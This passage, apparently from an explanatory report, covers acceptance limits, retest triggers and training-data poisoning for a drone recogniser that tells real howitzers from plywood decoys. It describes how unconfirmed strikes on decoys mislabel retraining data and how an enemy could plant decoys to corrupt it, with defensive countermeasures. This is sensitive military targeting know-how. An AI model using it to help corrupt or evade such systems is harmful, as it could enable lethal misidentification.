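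The proof covers only changes up to a fixed size, so it is useful for claims about patches and altered pixels. A plywood howitzer is a new object rather than a slightly altered picture of a tractor, so the proof doesn't show how hard the decoy is to detect. Evidence about decoys still has to come from trials.

### Limits for acceptance

The army should write down its limits, and the losses they are based on, before the first round. With the losses used here, the system should decide cases itself only if fewer than 5% of those decisions are wrong. The number of reviewers and the amount of work the army wants the system to take over set further limits.

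| Measure (all figures assumed) | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk without decoys | Below 5% | A question costs less than a riskier answer |
| Selective risk with the worst family in the final round | Below 5% | The enemy will choose this family |
| Coverage without decoys | At least 60% | Below this, the system saves too little work |
| Abstentions on real guns with decoys present | At most 30% | Otherwise decoys protect too many guns |
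| Questions per hour in a surge | At most 120 | Four reviewers can answer no more |

For the second limit, the tester mixes each family with real guns at the ratio the army expects. The upper end of the statistical range must meet the limit, not only the measured value. A small trial therefore makes acceptance harder, which gives the vendor a reason to support a larger one.

System A fails the second limit badly, and System B fails it narrowly, at 6% even on average. The army could still use either with restrictions. System A might search without approval where reconnaissance has found no decoys, and need a person's approval everywhere else. This only works if someone has the job of deciding when to reclassify a sector.

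### When to test again

An accepted system can stop meeting its limits without anyone touching it, because the enemy has changed. The army should repeat at least the final round after any of these events:

- The developers retrain the model, move the threshold or change the camera.
- Soldiers find a decoy of a new family.
- The enemy captures a drone with a readable copy of the model.
- An inspection confirms a false engagement that the limits should have made very unlikely.
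- The rate of flags or abstentions moves further than chance would explain.

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. If a system abstains on 30% of 1,000 independent cases a week, chance will usually keep the weekly figure between 27% and 33%. A week at 36% calls for an investigation, although clusters of similar objects make the real variation larger. Monitoring abstentions alone would miss the best decoys, because the system flags them without abstaining and they appear only as extra flags. The army can test for this directly by setting out a few plywood guns and flying unarmed drones past them every week.

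### When struck decoys become training data

Retraining can also make a recogniser worse at rejecting decoys. Suppose a drone destroys a plywood howitzer and nobody inspects the wreck. The log records a destroyed howitzer, and the developers add the drone's last pictures to the training set, labelled "howitzer". The next version of the recogniser will identify similar decoys as howitzers more often and with greater confidence.

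In the assumed case with three decoys per gun, only 30 of every 100 flagged objects are real. If the army strikes all 100 and records every strike as a success, 70 of the new training examples have the wrong label. If later photographs reveal half of the plywood decoys and the developers remove those 35 examples, 35 of the remaining 65, or 54%, are still mislabeled.

The damage would not show in the army's own statistics. The retrained recogniser is more confident in its labels, so it abstains less often, and the army carries out more strikes and records more successes. If the developers also draw their test pictures from the strike log, the test will count "howitzer" as the right answer for a plywood decoy, and accuracy will appear to rise.

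An enemy could cause this deliberately by setting out decoys that it wants the drones to hit. Bastian lists eight ways to attack a battlefield AI system, one of which is changing the environment to corrupt training data. DARPA plans to test corrupted data in SABER, but it does not promise that developers will retrain on everything the red team plants. The assumed army can include this in its own adaptive test by letting the developers train on their strike logs from the early rounds, as they would in war, and then comparing the resulting model with one trained on the true labels.

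The main protection is to record a strike as "unconfirmed" until there is independent evidence of what the drone hit, such as a later photograph, an explosion of stored ammunition or an inspection of the wreck. Unconfirmed strikes should stay out of the training data. This will slow retraining and over-represent targets that are easy to photograph or that explode, so the developers need to check that the training data still includes howitzers under nets. Test pictures should come only from trials in which the crew placed every object and knows what it was.
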